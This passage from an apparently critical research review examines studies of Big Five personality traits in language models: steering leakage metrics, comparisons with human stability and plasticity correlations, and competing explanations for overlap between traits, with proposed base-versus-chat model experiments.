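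They kept a trend only if a straight line explained at least 75% of its variance. For steered traits, 125 of 130 trends passed, but for the other traits only 289 of 520 did. They then calculated r_ij, the correlation between the scores for steered trait i and other trait j across the ten strengths, and averaged the values for upward and downward steering to get M_ij. Leakage is the average absolute size of these numbers over the 20 combinations of traits:

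λ = (1/5) Σᵢ (1/4) Σ_{j≠i} |M_ij|

Leakage (λ) was 0.7 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B, for example. The researchers describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but it is based on correlations, which don't measure the size of a movement. If agreeableness rises linearly by 2 points and openness by 0.1, their correlation is still 1.

The filter also limits what leakage can measure. Two trends that are each at least 75% linear must have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. If the correlations for upward and downward steering have the same sign, |M_ij| is at least 0.5. If they have opposite signs, they partly cancel and |M_ij| is at most 0.25. So a low λ mainly indicates that upward and downward steering moved the other traits the same way, as they might if strong steering made all answers less coherent. It doesn't show that the other traits stayed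 the same.

To compare the models with people, the researchers looked at the four pairs of traits that lie within stability or plasticity. A model counted as matching the human pattern for a pair only if the correlation had the right sign in all four cases, one for each trait steered in each direction.

| Pair | Sign in people | Models that matched, out of 13 | Overlap in BIG5-CHAT |
|---|---|---|---|
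| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | Positive | 10 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | Negative | 9 | −0.55 |
| Extraversion, openness | Positive | 4 | 0.68 |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | Negative | 1 | −0.41 |

The models matched the human pattern in 24 of 52 comparisons, or 46%, and no model matched on all four pairs. The researchers conclude that the models depart from the human traits of stability and plasticity, which may point to a gap between the models' representations and human psychology.

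But 46% is a high rate for such a strict criterion. If the four signs were independent coin flips, a pair would match about 6% of the time, or three times in 52. If each sign were right 82% of the time, 46% of pairs would match. A failed pair might have one wrong sign or four, and both count equally as failures in the overall rate.

But the chance rate is probably higher than 6%. The researchers ignored undefined correlations, so a pair with two usable signs presumably needed only those two to be right. Just over half of the trends for unsteered traits survived the filter, so a typical pair would have had about two usable signs, and chance would be nearer 25%. The signs are also unlikely to be independent, because a real relationship between two traits should appear in both directions of steering. The 24 matches therefore show some agreement with the human pattern, but less than a 6% chance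 rate would imply.

The correlation between conscientiousness and neuroticism is the best evidence of a gap between the models and people. Only Gemma-3-27B matched the human pattern, and only 22 of its 50 trends had passed the filter. In people, this is one of the most dependable of the ten correlations. Van der Linden and colleagues report an 80% credibility interval of −0.69 to −0.16, a range meant to contain the true correlation in 80% of populations. One possible reason for the mismatch is that anxious answers can sound careful, as when someone worries about a deadline and checks everything twice. The mismatch would then reflect the use of short written answers as much as the model's representation of neuroticism.

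The test also can't distinguish stability and plasticity from a general factor, because both predict the same sign for all four pairs. The six pairs between the groups would have been more informative, since the two-factor model predicts weaker relationships there. A more fundamental problem is that cross-trait effects differ from correlations across a population. The human equivalent would be an experiment that made people more conscientious and measured the change in their neuroticism. Without such an experiment, a mismatch between steering effects and questionnaire correlations doesn't show that the language model has learned a different trait structure from people's.

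### Why the patterns might match

At least four explanations could account for the agreement that does exist. They predict different overlaps and suggest different experiments.

| Source of the overlap | Largest overlaps expected between | Test |
|---|---|---|
| People described in text combine the traits | Traits that correlate most in people | Fine-tune on invented people whose traits are unrelated |
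| Trait words have similar meanings | Traits whose definitions are most alike | Compare with similarities between the definitions alone |
| Good qualities go together | The most strongly desirable traits | Use texts in which both poles are equally likeable |
| The model plays a trained assistant | The traits the assistant shows most | Compare the model before and after chat training |

Covariation among people explains the overlap between extraversion and openness better than the alternatives do. "Talkative" and "imaginative" don't mean similar things, but the two traits are tied for the highest correlation in the human meta-analysis. The same explanation fails for conscientiousness and extraversion, which have almost no overlap in BIG5-CHAT despite a human correlation of 0.29. Even a good match wouldn't show whether the model learned the covariation from human writing in general or the extraction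 picked it up from the particular texts used to compute the directions.

Similarity of meaning can't fully explain the agreement on the 385 scales, since removing near-synonyms lowered it only from 0.765 to 0.708. Prompts that named a character without mentioning the trait also produced a correlation of 0.707. But traits can be related in meaning without being synonyms, as "forgiving" and "kind" are, and the scenarios came from a model that had seen both trait words. Similarity of meaning may also shape the human ratings. If volunteers fill gaps in their memory of a character with traits that mean similar things, as Shweder and D'Andrade argued, a model that had learned only meanings would match them well.

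If the overlaps come from general evaluation, all ten should be positive once neuroticism is reversed, and a single factor should explain them. In BIG5-CHAT, all ten are positive and a single factor nearly explains them. The overlap between extraversion and openness is the main evidence that something else is involved. An experiment could control for the likeability of the texts by contrasting "cautious" with "bold" and "timid" with "reckless", for example. Both pairs run from restraint to daring, but both traits are attractive in the first pair and unattractive in the second. If the overlaps come from evaluation, they should mostly disappear with such texts.

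According to the assistant explanation, moving towards the high pole of a trait partly means moving towards the personality that chat models already have. In the five models that Bhandari and colleagues tested, the average unsteered ratings out of 5 were 4.4 for emotional stability (reversing the neuroticism score), 3.8 for agreeableness, 3.5 for openness, 2.9 for conscientiousness and 2.7 for extraversion. If this explanation is right, the first three traits should overlap most with the others. They do, with average overlaps between 0.38 and 0.48, compared with 0.36 for extraversion and 0.28 for conscientiousness. Conscientiousness and extraversion, the two lowest-rated traits, are also the pair that overlaps least. Qwen tended not to act out unpleasant traits unless it was playing a named character, which is more direct evidence that chat training affects extraction.

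These figures fit general evaluation almost as well, because developers train assistants to have desirable qualities. Comparing a chat model with its base model, the version before chat training, would help separate the two explanations. The base model should already show any overlap that comes from human writing, but much less of the overlap that comes from the assistant. Bhandari's group, the study of 385 scales and the steering study all used instruction-tuned models, so their results don't allow this comparison. Both versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are public, and the same texts and formula would work on each.
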